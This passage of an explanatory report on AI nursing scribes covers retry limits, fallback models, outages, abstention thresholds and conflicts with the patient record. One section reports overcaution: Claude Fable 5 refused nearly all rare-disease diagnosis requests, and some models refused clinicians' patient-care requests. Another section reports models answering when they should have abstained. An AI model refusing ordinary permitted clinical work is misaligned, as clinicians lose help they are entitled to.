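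A model that continues a nursing note after it was cut off could lose "on the left" from the pain entry. It is safer to discard unfinished prose and generate it again from shorter pieces of the dictation. With a flowsheet, the system could keep completed entries that pass their checks, as long as it tells the nurse that others may be missing.

### Why retries need a limit

No check is perfect, so each retry is another chance for a bad draft to pass. Suppose the model produces a good draft 30% of the time for a hard encounter, perhaps one with several speakers and a noisy room, and the check passes 95% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones.

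On the first attempt, the system delivers a good note in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of cases and a bad one in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21%. The check rejects the other 50.5%. If the system retries after each rejection, it makes a second attempt in 50.5% of cases and a third in 0.505² = 25.5%. The chance of delivering a bad note within three attempts is therefore 0.21 × (1 + 0.505 + 0.255), or about 37%.

| Attempts allowed | Good note delivered | Bad note delivered | No note delivered |
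|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 21.0% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 50.2% | 37.0% | 12.9% |
| No limit | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0% |

In these encounters, retries add about three bad notes for every four good ones. That tradeoff isn't worth it if a colleague may act on a bad note, because a blank field at least shows that something is missing.

Most encounters are easier than this, and the system can't tell in advance which ones are hard, but each rejection makes it more likely that the encounter is a hard one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters are hard and the other 900 yield a good draft 95% of the time. The chance that an encounter is hard rises from 10% to about 40% after one rejection and about 81% after two. About 4% of the notes delivered on the first attempt would be bad, compared with 13% on the second and 30% on the third. A note that took three attempts therefore deserves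 much more suspicion than one that passed immediately, and the system should show the nurse how many attempts it took.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A specific repair instruction can improve the odds, as the MedNotes results suggest. But if the speech recogniser misheard a word, every draft may repeat the same mistake. Dehkalani and colleagues derive a more general version in which the risk can differ between attempts. The total risk is then the first attempt's risk plus the chance of a repair multiplied by the second attempt's risk.

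The right number of repair attempts is uncertain, but one with a specific instruction seems a sensible starting point, because the third round in MedNotes fixed only 4% of all notes. Retries after a dropped connection need a limit on waiting time instead, because no check has rejected a draft. Each dictation also needs an identifier so that a repeated request can't file the same entries twice.

### When the provider refuses

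Some providers run safety filters that block requests flagged as dangerous, and sending the same request again rarely helps. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals for ten and Claude Fable 5 for three, and both refused again when the researchers repeated the requests. Several of the ten were clinicians' requests about patient care. Each model answered the conversations the other had refused, which supports using a second model as a fallback.

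A model can also refuse nearly every request of one kind. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave four models 1,122 lists of symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases for each. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the lists, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. When asked again without the clinical role in the instructions, Fable 5 answered only 104 of the 1,115. It also refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

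Anthropic had said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this fallback in any of the 1,945 refusals across their eight tests, probably because they had not enabled it. They used the API, through which other software sends requests to a model, and their published methods do not mention turning the fallback on. Anthropic's June documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, already described it as something API customers had to request. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also describes how Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the customer had enabled the fallback. A hospital that tried the model in one of those apps could therefore expect a fallback that its own system lacked.

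Later versions should refuse fewer medical requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to prevent its use in making weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in the company's tests and allowed more clinical tasks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports an 85% reduction since the original launch for basic biology and medical questions, which appears to be the same improvement.

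No one seems to have repeated the rare-disease test on a later version. If the 85% reduction applied evenly, about 167 of the 1,115 refusals would remain, but the true number could be much higher or lower. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test unrelated to medicine, refusals fell from 80% with Fable 5 to 41% with Fable 5.1. Nearly all of those refusals came from the cybersecurity filter, so the figures are weak evidence about nursing notes, but they show how much a refusal rate can change between versions. A hospital should test the exact version it plans to use on typical dictations, including some about overdoses and infections, which may be closer to the filters' targets than a hip replacement is.

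Anthropic's documentation contains several other details that matter for a fallback:

- The automatic switch responds only to refusals. If the first model is overloaded or has a server error, the hospital's software has to handle the failure itself. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands.
- A customer can name the fallback models or let Anthropic choose. Naming them ensures that the hospital has tested whichever model writes the note. The reply also identifies the model that answered, and the system should log this.
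- If a refusal interrupts a reply that is arriving piece by piece, the second model continues from the first one's text. If the software requests the whole reply at once, the second model starts afresh, which avoids the problems of salvaged text.
- Asking a model to copy its private reasoning into the form can itself trigger a refusal, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for that. Asking for the evidence behind an entry is allowed, so source links should be safe.

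### Outages

During a full outage, there may be no other model to switch to. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but Okonkwo and colleagues note that public API access had to be restored on 1 July. An AI scribe built only on that model would have been unavailable for part of those three weeks. Staff can also lose access to patient records. In May 2024, a ransomware attack locked staff at Ascension, a large American hospital group, out of their electronic records, and nurses charted on paper for weeks.

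Nobody seems to have published figures on how often scribes go down, or studied how nurses cope when they do. The steps below are based on how the systems work, not on trials.

The first step is to keep an encrypted recording on the device until the nurse signs the note, so that a failure at the provider doesn't lose the audio. Some products, including the scribe at Singapore General Hospital, never store recordings, so after a failure partway through, the nurse would have to write the note from memory. Hospitals that want to store audio temporarily need rules on patient consent, access and deletion.

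The software also has to alert staff immediately when output fails. A nurse who thinks the scribe is working may not write down or memorise the numbers, and will remember fewer of them an hour later. The system should test its connection before dictation starts and show any failure on the same screen, with a plain instruction to chart by hand. After several failures in a row, it should switch the whole ward to manual charting and test the connection in the background, so that every nurse doesn't have to wait through the same timeout.

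Nurses then chart manually, either in the flowsheet or, if the record is also down, on paper. Wards need printed forms and a recent copy of each patient's allergies and medicines, because nurses can't use the record during an outage. Nurses also need to keep practising manual charting, since one who has dictated every assessment for a year will be slower at the flowsheet. In the invented case, the nurse should tell the responsible colleague directly about the blood pressure of 98/54 and chart it afterwards.

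When the system returns, staff have to enter what they recorded while it was down. Each late entry needs both the time of the observation and the time of entry. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enters it at 14:00, the chart must not display it as the latest reading. Otherwise, a colleague could give or withhold a medicine based on a five-hour-old value.

If the scribe automatically processes the backlog of stored audio, it may duplicate entries the nurse has already made by hand, possibly with different values. It should offer these late drafts for comparison and file nothing without confirmation. The nurse will also be reviewing them hours after seeing the patient, when an invented detail is harder to recognise.

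## When the output is uncertain

A draft can be complete and correctly formatted and still contain entries that have little or no evidence to support them. The system then has to show each doubtful entry or leave it blank. The choice depends on how likely the entry is to be wrong and how much worse an error would be than a blank.

### A field, a section or the whole note

Withholding the whole note loses more correct information than any other option, because a single doubtful entry can trigger it. If a note has twelve entries and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 46% of notes will contain at least one error. Even with a perfect error detector, this policy would withhold nearly half of all notes, although most of the entries in them are correct.

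Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared ways to keep hallucinations from reaching clinicians unnoticed. On notes drafted from conversations between doctors and patients, a rule that judged each note by its least supported sentence rejected 83.6% of the notes to meet a safety target. Flagging individual sentences met the same target by marking about four sentences per note, or 13.7% of the text.

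When the system leaves a field blank, the nurse loses only that entry. But some entries only make sense together. A systolic pressure without the diastolic is of limited use, and "pain 6 out of 10" without a side could lead a colleague to assume the pain is in the operated hip. The system should keep or withhold such entries as a group. Leaving out a whole section makes sense when the doubt affects all of it, for example when the software can't determine whether the patient or a visitor gave the history. Withholding the whole note is best reserved for problems such as an unusable recording or doubt about which patient the note concerns.

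The system could also keep a doubtful entry and mark it with a warning. This suits prose, where a reviewer can fix one phrase, but a warning doesn't guarantee a correction. In a small study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that the software had flagged and 58% of those it had missed. The clinicians were co-authors and reviewed test documents, so the result is only suggestive. A blank still seems safer than a flagged number for a pulse that a colleague may act on within minutes.

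### When a blank costs less than an error

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who worked out when declining is cheaper. The rule follows from comparing two average costs. Let *p* be the chance that an entry is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *B* the cost of a blank. A correct entry costs nothing, so filling in the field costs *p* × *E* on average. Leaving it blank costs *B* whatever the true value is. The blank is cheaper when *B* is less than *p* × *E*, or in other words when

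*p* > *B* / *E*

Suppose recording a wrong pulse is 100 times as bad as leaving it blank, because a colleague could treat the patient based on the wrong number, while measuring the pulse again takes about a minute. The system should then leave the pulse blank whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. In the invented case, an alarm drowned out the number, so any pulse in the draft is a guess with far more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and the system should leave the field blank.

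Suppose the patient also mentions that a sister will help at home, and there is a 15% chance that the software misheard "sister". If an error here is only four times as bad as a blank, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%, so the system should fill in the field. For a pulse, a 15% chance of error would be fifteen times the threshold.

The ratios of 100 and 4 are illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for nursing entries. A hospital has to choose them with its nurses, separately for each kind of field. The right ratio can also change within one topic. For example, a sister's help may be a minor detail on the second day after surgery but important on the day of discharge.

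### Signals that an entry may be wrong

Chow's rule needs a value for *p*, which software can estimate in several ways. A useful estimate has to be well calibrated, which *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines to mean that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. It also has to separate right entries from wrong ones. A system that assigned 90% confidence to every entry would be perfectly calibrated if 90% were correct, but its figures couldn't show which entries to leave blank.

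Speech recognisers assign a probability to each word or part of a word. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested these probabilities in a mid-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by adding noise to recorded sentences. Even with little noise, a confidence threshold that let through a quarter of the errors also rejected about a quarter of the correct output. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 10–20% of the output was wrong but had a confidence above 70%. A correction step reduced the average share of these high-confidence errors from 11.1% to 6.6%. The sentences were not clinical, but a bedside alarm can easily be louder than a nurse's voice.

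A word that the recogniser drops has no confidence score. Dropped words were the most common error in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*. The software should therefore also check for a field name with no value after it, such as "pulse" followed directly by "pain".

The value's own confidence score is the one that matters, because an average over the sentence can hide it. If five words score 99% and the number scores 50%, the average is still 91%. One wrong character can be serious. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, one product changed a creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 0.57 to 9.57, and another changed "with nodal metastasis" to "no metastases". *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) found that word error rate, the usual measure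 of transcription accuracy, correlated poorly with clinicians' ratings of how much the errors mattered.

Many transcription errors never reach the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found an average of 13.9 errors per transcript across four products, and about a fifth of them carried over into the note. Leaving fields blank because of doubtful words that the draft never used would create needless work.

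Short answers should get a second check. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a check for one-word replies in which a second model uses the rest of the conversation to choose between similar-sounding words. It reduced errors from 2.4% to 0.2% and took a tenth of a second. But the method favours the word that fits the context, which could be dangerous when the true answer is unexpected. In the invented case, it might favour pain on the right because the operation was on the right.

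Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer each time. The software generates the entry several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "pulse 78" and "HR 78" fall in the same group. Semantic entropy, which *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. Ten identical answers give 0. Four answers of 78, three of 80 and three of 72 give about 1.09, a sign that the output is uncertain.

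Agreement between repeated outputs predicts errors only moderately well. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested it on fields extracted from documents that were not specifically clinical. Given one correct and one wrong entry, agreement across five attempts ranked the correct one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on many signals, including the legibility of the scanned text, reached about 93%. Legibility helped because poor scans caused many of the errors. Audio quality might also help predict errors on a ward, but this is untested.

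Repeated answers can also agree on something false, such as a misheard word or a stock phrase like "clean and dry". *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that models were overconfident on difficult clinical problems even when confidence was measured by how often their answers agreed. Each repetition adds to computing costs. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) leaves open how to score a whole paragraph.

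The simplest way to gauge uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. This can work well for narrow questions. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reported whether clinical findings were present or absent, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The method does worse on questions about medical images, where *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence and that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. The wording of an answer is an even weaker guide. When models in *What's in a Name?* (2026) accepted an invented drug as real, 66–98% of their answers expressed no doubt.

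The last signal is failure to find a passage that supports the entry. Bedi and colleagues built a system in which a judge model rated each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and the software averaged the ratings. The system caught 87.5% of the hallucinated sentences in the conversation-based notes. Based on the published rates, only about 28% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinations, so clinicians would also have to check many correct sentences.

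For a measured value such as a pulse, the system should first check for a supporting passage. If nobody said a number, the field stays blank regardless of the other signals. If somebody did, the system should next check the recogniser's confidence in that number. Agreement and stated confidence can add evidence. No study seems to have tested these signals on nursing flowsheets.

### What goes wrong when the confidence figure is wrong

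Chow's rule gives bad results if the estimate of *p* is inaccurate. Suppose the system estimates a 0.5% chance of error for each of 1,000 pulse readings, but 5% of them are wrong. It fills in all 1,000 because the estimate is below the 1% threshold. That threshold treats one error as being as harmful as 100 blanks, so the 50 errors do as much harm as 5,000 blanks, five times the harm of leaving every reading blank.

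A system can also be too cautious. If it estimates a 30% chance of error for each of 1,000 social details when only 5% would be wrong, it leaves them all blank. Filling them in would have produced 50 errors. If each error is as harmful as four blanks, leaving all 1,000 blank does five times as much harm as filling them in.

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of official drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A correction learned from one type of document could therefore make the model's confidence estimates less accurate on another.

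Hospitals can recalibrate a confidence figure by comparing it with the accuracy on a sample of their own entries. In *Unknown is not normal*, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 1.4 points to 0.2 for Haiku and from 4.8 to 0.2 for a small Qwen model. A 1.4-point gap makes little difference to a 25% threshold, but it would matter for the pulse, where it exceeds the entire 1% allowed.

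A hospital would need about 300 pulse readings without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Few hospitals will have that many labelled readings from noisy recordings, which is another reason to require a supporting passage or a monitor reading for vital signs.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of fields that the system fills in. Error, which the technical literature calls risk, is the share of those fields that are wrong. If the confidence figures are reasonably reliable, leaving the lowest-confidence fields blank lowers both coverage and error.

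Suppose a system processes 1,000 fields. The chance of error is 0.5% for 600 of them, 2% for 200, 10% for 100, and 40% for the last 100. The table shows the expected result as the system leaves more groups blank. Losses are measured in blanks, so each blank counts as 1.

| Fields left blank | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among filled fields | Cost if an error equals 100 blanks | Cost if an error equals 4 blanks |
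|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57 | 5.7% | 5,700 | 228 |
| The 40% group | 90% | 17 | 1.9% | 1,800 | 168 |
| The 10% and 40% groups | 80% | 7 | 0.9% | 900 | 228 |
| All but the 0.5% group | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 700 | 412 |

The best coverage is 60% if all the fields are pulses and 90% if they are all social details. Chow's rule gives these results with thresholds of 1% and 25%, respectively. The rule applies to each field separately, so it leaves blank the 200 pulses with a 2% chance of error. It does this even though the average error rate at 80% coverage, which includes these pulses and the 600 safer ones, is already below 1%.

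The trade-off is this favourable only when the system ranks the fields well. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one common ranking method discarded about as many correct predictions as errors. Such a ranking reduces coverage with little improvement in safety.

Fuller checks can reduce errors with a small loss of coverage. In *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), replacing a simple support threshold with a fuller set of checks on answers to medical questions reduced the share of unsupported claims from 4.2% to 1.0%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 96.2%. When a vendor quotes a low error rate, a buyer should ask for the coverage too, because a system can look accurate by answering only the easy questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*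 (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage for this reason.

### Setting a threshold to meet a target

Conformal methods use past notes in which someone has labelled the errors to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen target. The confidence figures don't need to be well calibrated.

Bedi and colleagues used such a method to limit the share of notes with at least one hallucinated sentence that nobody flagged. Their software tries different thresholds on the labelled notes and counts how many notes fail at each one. It picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

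(failed notes + 1) / (labelled notes + 1) ≤ target

Adding one to both the number of failed notes and the total number of notes allows for the small sample. With 99 labelled notes, up to 14 may fail if the target failure rate is 15%, and none may fail if it is 1%.

Across five sets of medical documents, between 5.7% and 12.8% failed, so the method met its 15% target. But 15% is a loose target for a ward, because it allows a missed hallucination in about one note in seven. Strict targets can be impossible to meet. When Shrestha and Kim set a 5% limit on errors among the findings that two models extracted from radiology reports, the method rejected every finding. At 10%, it rejected 19.6% of findings from Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% from GPT-4.1. The two models were about equally accurate, but Llama's confidence figures were better at separating correct findings from incorrect ones. Even then,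 about 13% of the accepted findings were wrong, more than the target allowed, possibly because their formula does not adjust for a small sample.

An error target for the whole note can also hide a field with many errors. The drug label extractions were 97.7% correct overall, so a 5% error limit accepted all of them, even though only 74.3% were correct in the section on use in children. A nursing system needs a separate threshold for each important field, because hundreds of easy entries may otherwise hide errors in the pulse field.

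The guarantee assumes that new notes and labelled notes are like random draws from the same set. This assumption fails when a hospital opens a children's ward, changes microphones or updates its language model. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, 17.5% failed, above the 15% limit. The failure rate often stayed within the target under the other changes they tested, but the method no longer guaranteed this. Changing the model that wrote the notes also changed the workload: after recalibration, the system flagged 13.7% of sentences written by Llama 3.3 and 62.0% of those written by GPT-5. A hospital should recalibrate after every model update and expect the number of flags to change.

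Even with similar patients and unchanged software, the guarantee holds only on average. A system could meet its target across the hospital but fail much more often for patients who speak softly or through an interpreter.

A conformal prediction guarantee covers only errors as the labels define them. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that offer several draft reports and aim to include at least one acceptable draft 70% of the time. The thresholds relied on an automatic score that had no positive relationship with radiologists' judgments of the same drafts. When radiologists judged the results, one method included an acceptable draft 67–68% of the time, and the other exceeded the target only by offering nearly all ten drafts. Nurses should therefore define and label the errors that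 matter on their wards before anyone sets a threshold.

### Models that answer when they should not

Much of this fallback machinery is needed because models do not reliably decline to answer when they lack information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five leading models on medical exam questions. They removed the correct answer from half of the questions and told the models to abstain if no option was right. When no option was right, the models still chose one 55–81% of the time on one exam and 53–82% on the other. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the average rate from about 70% to 48%. With these instructions, most models lost little accuracy on the answerable questions, but Grok 3 lost more.

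When a patient's question lacked necessary details, the models gave an inappropriate answer 73–96% of the time if it sounded harmless, but 5–36% of the time if it suggested an emergency. This is worrying for nursing notes, because a missing pulse reading on a routine assessment also looks harmless.

The exam results probably overstate the problem for documentation, because exam questions include plausible wrong answers and an empty form field does not. In the PhantomFill tests, the best models did use an "unknown" option on a form. The models that Handler and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also now have successors.

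In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues removed key details from medical questions and separately added an explicit option to abstain. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did, and using larger models or step-by-step reasoning helped little. The wording of the option also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), when the right answer was missing, GPT-5.2 abstained in over half the cases if the option rejected the other answers, but in only a quarter if the option was "I don't know". A designer should test several wordings and not assume that an accurate model will abstain well. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the two models whose grading came closest to physicians' never abstained.

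### "Not heard", "not discussed" and "not assessed"

Besides "not heard" and "not assessed", a form needs an option for items that nobody mentioned. Each calls for its own wording on screen.

| Reason | What happened | Wording on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Not heard | Someone gave a value, but the recording is unclear | "Pulse not heard. Repeat it or type it in." |
| Not discussed | The recording contains nothing about the item | "Wound not mentioned. Did you inspect it?" |
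| Not assessed | The nurse has confirmed that the check did not take place | "Wound not assessed." |

Software can't infer "not assessed" from silence, because a nurse may inspect a wound without mentioning it. The system should therefore start with "not discussed" and ask the nurse. It should record "not assessed" only if the nurse says so, in the dictation or in reply. "Not heard" describes a fault in the recording, so it belongs on the review screen and not in the permanent chart.

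Models easily confuse missing information with a negative finding. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) had a model answer 17 questions about discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". So whether a note that doesn't mention falls became "no history of falls" could depend on how a developer worded the prompt.

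Treating missing information as normal can change a patient's risk category. *Unknown is not normal* examined the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain, on 125 case reports. Only 12.8% of the reports contained enough information to determine the score. Treating every missing item as normal gave the right risk category 22% of the time.

The system can also ask for the missing fact while the nurse is still at the bedside. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information from passing the case to a clinician, because a simple question may resolve the doubt. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a scribe that asks the one question most likely to improve the note. Under its instructions, it must not name a drug, test or value that appears in neither the transcript nor the draft, and it must not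 ask anything if the draft is adequate. In the invented case, the system should ask "What was the pulse?" rather than "Was the pulse 78?", which would invite a busy nurse to agree.

### The cost of too many blanks

Each blank takes little time to resolve, but Jacques and colleagues cite 631 to 875 entries per nurse per shift. If a nurse dictated all of them, the system left 10% blank and each blank took 20 seconds to resolve, the nurse would spend 21 to 29 minutes per shift on blanks. If the system left 40% blank, the nurse would spend 84 to 117 minutes, which is most of the two hours that the nurse at Mercy reported saving.

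Caution about omissions can create even more work for clinicians. To meet their target on one hospital's discharge summaries, Bedi and colleagues had to show the clinician an average of 236 sentences from the record per summary. That is about two thirds of the source text, so reviewing them may save little effort over reading the whole record.

Too many blanks could also make the chart less safe. A nurse who sees fifty may start to click "not assessed" without thinking, or type a likely value to clear the screen. No study seems to have measured this effect in nursing, but if it occurs, the fiftieth blank does more harm than the first. Chow's rule assigns every blank the same penalty, so thresholds that seem reasonable for each field may produce too many blanks over a whole shift.

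Designers should keep the strictest thresholds for the few fields where an error could quickly harm a patient, and accept more uncertainty in the others. For vital signs, a connection to the bedside monitor could fill many of the fields left blank without loosening the threshold, if the software matches each reading to the right patient and time.

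## When the draft contradicts the record

Even when the microphone catches every word, a draft can conflict with the patient's record. The draft may misstate what someone said, the speaker may have misspoken, or the record may be wrong or out of date. The system can rewrite a faulty draft by itself, but only the speaker can confirm that they misspoke, and only someone authorized to change the record can correct it.

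Sometimes a draft contradicts the record even though nobody has made a mistake. The chart may not yet list a medicine that a doctor started an hour ago, or a patient may have pain in a leg that nobody operated on.

### Finding the source of a mismatch

Software can rule out some explanations before it interrupts anyone. A sensible order is:

1. Confirm that the recording and the chart belong to the same patient, because every other comparison depends on it.
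2. Compare the draft with the transcript. If they differ, the draft is probably wrong, and the system can generate the entry again.
3. Compare the transcript with the audio, for example by running a second speech recogniser on the few seconds that matter.
4. Search the rest of the transcript for a correction.
5. Check that the two statements concern the same thing at the same time.
6. Look up who made the entry in the record, when, and whether that person assessed the patient or copied an older note.
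7. If the conflict remains, ask the nurse.

The transcript alone will resolve many conflicts. In one consultation from the census by Fox and colleagues, someone recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, and the scribe wrote 7.0%. If the chart held a laboratory result of 7.7%, checking the draft against the chart would reveal the conflict. The transcript would then show that the draft was wrong, so the nurse would not need to review the conflict.

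Searching for a correction matters because scribes can keep a statement after the speaker has corrected it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists this among their predictable faults. If a nurse says "left, sorry, right" and the draft keeps "left", the model has restored an error the nurse had already corrected.

Testing whether two statements really conflict saves the most work. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 notes by hospital staff with the tables of vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions and similar data in the same patients' charts. The tables did not support 286 of the 1,704 items in the nursing notes (16.8%), or about eight per note. The share was 41.6% for discharge summaries. People wrote all these notes, so AI scribes did not cause the mismatches.

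Many of these items were probably not contradictions, because the annotators used the same label for information missing from the tables. A system that asked about all of them would interrupt a nurse eight times per note. The system should flag a conflict only when the record holds a different value for the same item.

Kwon and colleagues also built software to do the comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, it reached the right verdict on about 73% of the nursing items under the more lenient of two scoring standards. In a separate test, filtering out past events and future plans before the comparison raised the share of checked items it got right from 63% to 72%. Newer models may do better, but the filter will still be useful because a statement that a patient took warfarin last year does not contradict a chart without warfarin.

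The software also has to read the right part of the record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal thoughts that fitted nurses' work badly, partly because it used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's running problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. A check on which side was operated on should read the surgeon's operation note before any later summary.

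### How errors stay in the record

Because clinicians copy old text into new notes, an error made during one hospital stay can remain in the record after that stay ends. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted that they had forgotten to update copied text, especially when work was hectic. They described risks such as carrying forward a care plan that no longer suited the patient. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, traced the practice through 60,127 progress notes from an intensive care unit.

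Counting how many notes agree is misleading when some are copies. Suppose ten notes read "no known allergies", and a clinician who asks about allergies has a 10% chance of missing one that the patient has. If ten clinicians each asked independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be one in ten billion. If one clinician asked and nine copied the answer, the chance is still 10%. Software that checks a dictated statement against the record should look for the original entry and ignore the copies.

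A further problem is that language models tend to accept what a medical document states. Omar, Sorin and colleagues measured this in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, and the researchers asked 20 models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. The models accepted the false recommendation nearly half the time.

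Language models accepted far fewer false claims from social media posts than from discharge notes, whose formal style may have made the errors look credible. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* also reports that models with extra medical training did worse than general ones and that GPT-4o did best. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's leading models may well be harder to mislead. The result is more worrying for a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers.

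Better models will not remove the problem for nursing notes. With enough medical knowledge, a model can flag cold milk as bad advice for someone who is bleeding, but that knowledge can't show that "no known allergies" is false for a particular patient, because the statement is true of many people. Only the patient, a relative or another document can correct it.

### The two conflicts in the invented case

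Suppose the audio confirms that the nurse said "left" and didn't correct it later in the dictation. The draft is then accurate, and either the nurse misspoke or the patient has a new symptom. The operation note can't show which, but earlier pain entries help a little. If a colleague charted pain on the right four hours ago, the nurse more likely misspoke. But software that changed drafts to match earlier entries would erase the kind of change that nurses assess patients to find.

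The system should therefore ask "Where is the pain?" and offer left, right, both and elsewhere, with nothing selected in advance so that, as with the missing pulse, the question does not suggest an answer. If the pain is on the left, a colleague should hear about it promptly, because new leg pain after a hip replacement can be a sign of a blood clot.

With the penicillin rash, the record is more likely to be wrong than the draft. "No known allergies" means only that nobody had reported one at the time of the entry, and the patient has now described a reaction. But a childhood rash may have come from the infection rather than the penicillin, so the nurse should not have to decide whether the patient is allergic. The nurse can confirm what the patient said, and a pharmacist or prescriber can assess it. Until then, anyone prescribing for the patient should see the reported reaction, since avoiding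 penicillin for a day usually does less harm than giving it to someone with a serious allergy.

The screen for this conflict might look like this:

| | Today's conversation | Patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Rash from penicillin in childhood | No known allergies |
| Source | Patient, speaking to the nurse (button to play the clip) | Allergy list, entry by a clinic nurse |
| Date | Today, 09:12 | 14 March 2019 |

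Below it is one question: "Did the patient report a reaction to penicillin?" The nurse can answer "yes", "no" or "can't confirm now". If the answer is "yes", the system adds the rash to the allergy list as a patient-reported reaction with today's date. The 2019 entry stays in the chart's history. If the answer is "can't confirm now", the system keeps both statements in the chart, marks the new one as unconfirmed and sends the question to a named person.

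Some evidence supports keeping such questions few and simple. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* tested up to five questions per visit on records of real primary care visits. Without questions, drafts contained 46.9% of the facts in the reference notes. That rose to 48.2% after one question and 48.8% after five. Yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact produced nearly all of the gain. A model with access to the correct answers answered in place of the clinician, so the study can't show how a tired nurse would respond. The questions also addressed gaps in the draft, not conflicts with the record.

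About 8% of the questions made the note worse. Of the harmful questions about notes and billing codes combined, 39% asked for something that the draft or transcript already settled. In 40% of cases, the answer contained nothing new but the model rewrote the text anyway, risking damage to correct content. After the nurse answers, the system should change only the disputed entry.

### Which conflicts should stop filing

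How the system handles a conflict between the draft and the record should depend on how quickly a colleague might act on the entry and how much harm that could cause. Requiring staff to respond to every conflict will delay notes over trivial details, but only displaying conflicts will let dangerous ones through. No study seems to have tested a way of dividing conflicts like the one below, so a hospital should settle the details with its nurses.

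| Conflict | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The recording and the chart belong to different patients | File nothing | Every entry would go into the wrong chart |
| Resuscitation status | Keep the existing order, require an answer and alert the responsible doctor | Staff may act on it within seconds |
| Allergy, medication or side of the body | Hold back the disputed entry until someone answers, and file the rest | A wrong entry can lead directly to wrong treatment |
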